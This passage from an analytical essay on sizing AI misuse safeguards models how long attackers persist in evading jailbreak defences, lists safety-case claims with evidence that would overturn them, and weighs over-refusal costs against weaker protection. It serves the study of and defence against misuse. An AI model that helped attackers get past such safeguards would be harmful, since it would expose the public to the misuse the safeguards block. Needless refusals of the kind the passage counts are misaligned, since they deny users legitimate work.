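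In an invented example, a novice needs 90 answers, makes three requests a day and must spend another 60 days evading the safeguards, so the project takes 90 days instead of 30. If better attacks halve the evasion time, the safeguards lose one bit, but the project only becomes a third shorter, at 60 days. The effect on risk depends on how many people would persist that long. If 5 percent would continue for 90 days and 10 percent for 60, twice as many would persist long enough to finish. With a more patient group of attackers, the same loss might hardly change the risk.

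AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this link to risk as a way to set deployment thresholds. The developer chooses the largest acceptable risk and acts when the estimate approaches it. A developer can also decide in advance what evidence would undermine each part of the argument. The table's first two columns summarize Clymer and colleagues' case, and the third gives examples of evidence that would contradict it.

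| Claim | Support | Evidence that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written policies | A practice response or real repair that takes longer |
| The red team is more capable than the expected attackers | Hiring standards and pay | A novice who finds a universal jailbreak before the red team does |
| The test requests represent real misuse | Expert judgment | Dangerous projects that rely on other kinds of request |
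| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Only the patching schedule differs | A classifier that the developer loosens after the test |
| A sudden jailbreak would leave time to react | Simulation with a three-month delay | A route to serious harm that takes days |

Writing down these conditions makes the case easier to check, but much of it still rests on expert judgment. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer could make the estimated risk look acceptable by choosing a favorable figure for how soon attackers give up, so outside reviewers need to see how much the conclusion changes with that figure.

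### The adaptation buffer

A safeguard on a capability may only need to last through the adaptation buffer, which Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes as the gap between frontier models and widely available ones. Defenders might use that time, for example, to repair vulnerable software before a freely available model can find its flaws.

The length of the buffer could serve as a planning horizon. In July 2026, AISI reported that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. At the 13-fold rate, having $14,200 left after four months would require about $33,000 today. Seven months would require about $63,000, and a year $185,000.

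The buffer ends early if any equally capable model has weak safeguards. An attacker who can't afford to break Claude Fable 5 may be able to use another company's model, and FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at $58. Strengthening the best-defended model therefore gives defenders little extra time if a similar capability is available elsewhere at that price, and the extra time helps only if they use it. When the buffer ends, the old model's safeguards matter less for that capability, but only because attackers have an alternative.

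### The cost of too much margin and too little

An excessive margin causes more refusals of harmless requests. Even the small increase from Anthropic's first practical classifier amounts to 3,800 more refusals per million ordinary requests. The effect varies by subject. AISI points out that safeguards are easier to build where a dangerous request has few harmless uses. A cybersecurity filter is likely to block more legitimate work than a filter for a narrow set of biological weapons, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

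Large margins can also delay releases and use up staff time and computing. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Aumasson makes a similar complaint about ciphers with too many rounds, though the extra rounds only make a cipher slower. Developers whose tests repeatedly predict disasters that don't happen may also start to ignore the results.

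One way to compare these costs is to estimate the harm that another bit of strength would prevent. Suppose the extra bit would cost $5 million a year in refusals, delays and computing, and would halve a 1 percent annual chance of a successful attack. It is worth adding if the attack would do more than $1 billion in harm. The extra bit easily passes that test for a possible mass-casualty weapon, but not for help with a minor fraud. A single discount for every kind of request would therefore be too small for some and needlessly expensive for others.

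These figures are also invented, and the hardest one to estimate is how much another bit reduces the chance of an attack. If attackers are likely to find a method that bypasses the whole safeguard, the extra bit may barely reduce that chance. The developer would then do more good by spending the $5 million on detecting and responding to jailbreaks.

The developer of a hosted model can loosen a filter that refuses too much or strengthen one that is too weak, although strengthening it doesn't undo harm already done. As AISI notes, developers permanently give up that option when they release a model's weights openly, so any margin has to be in place before release.
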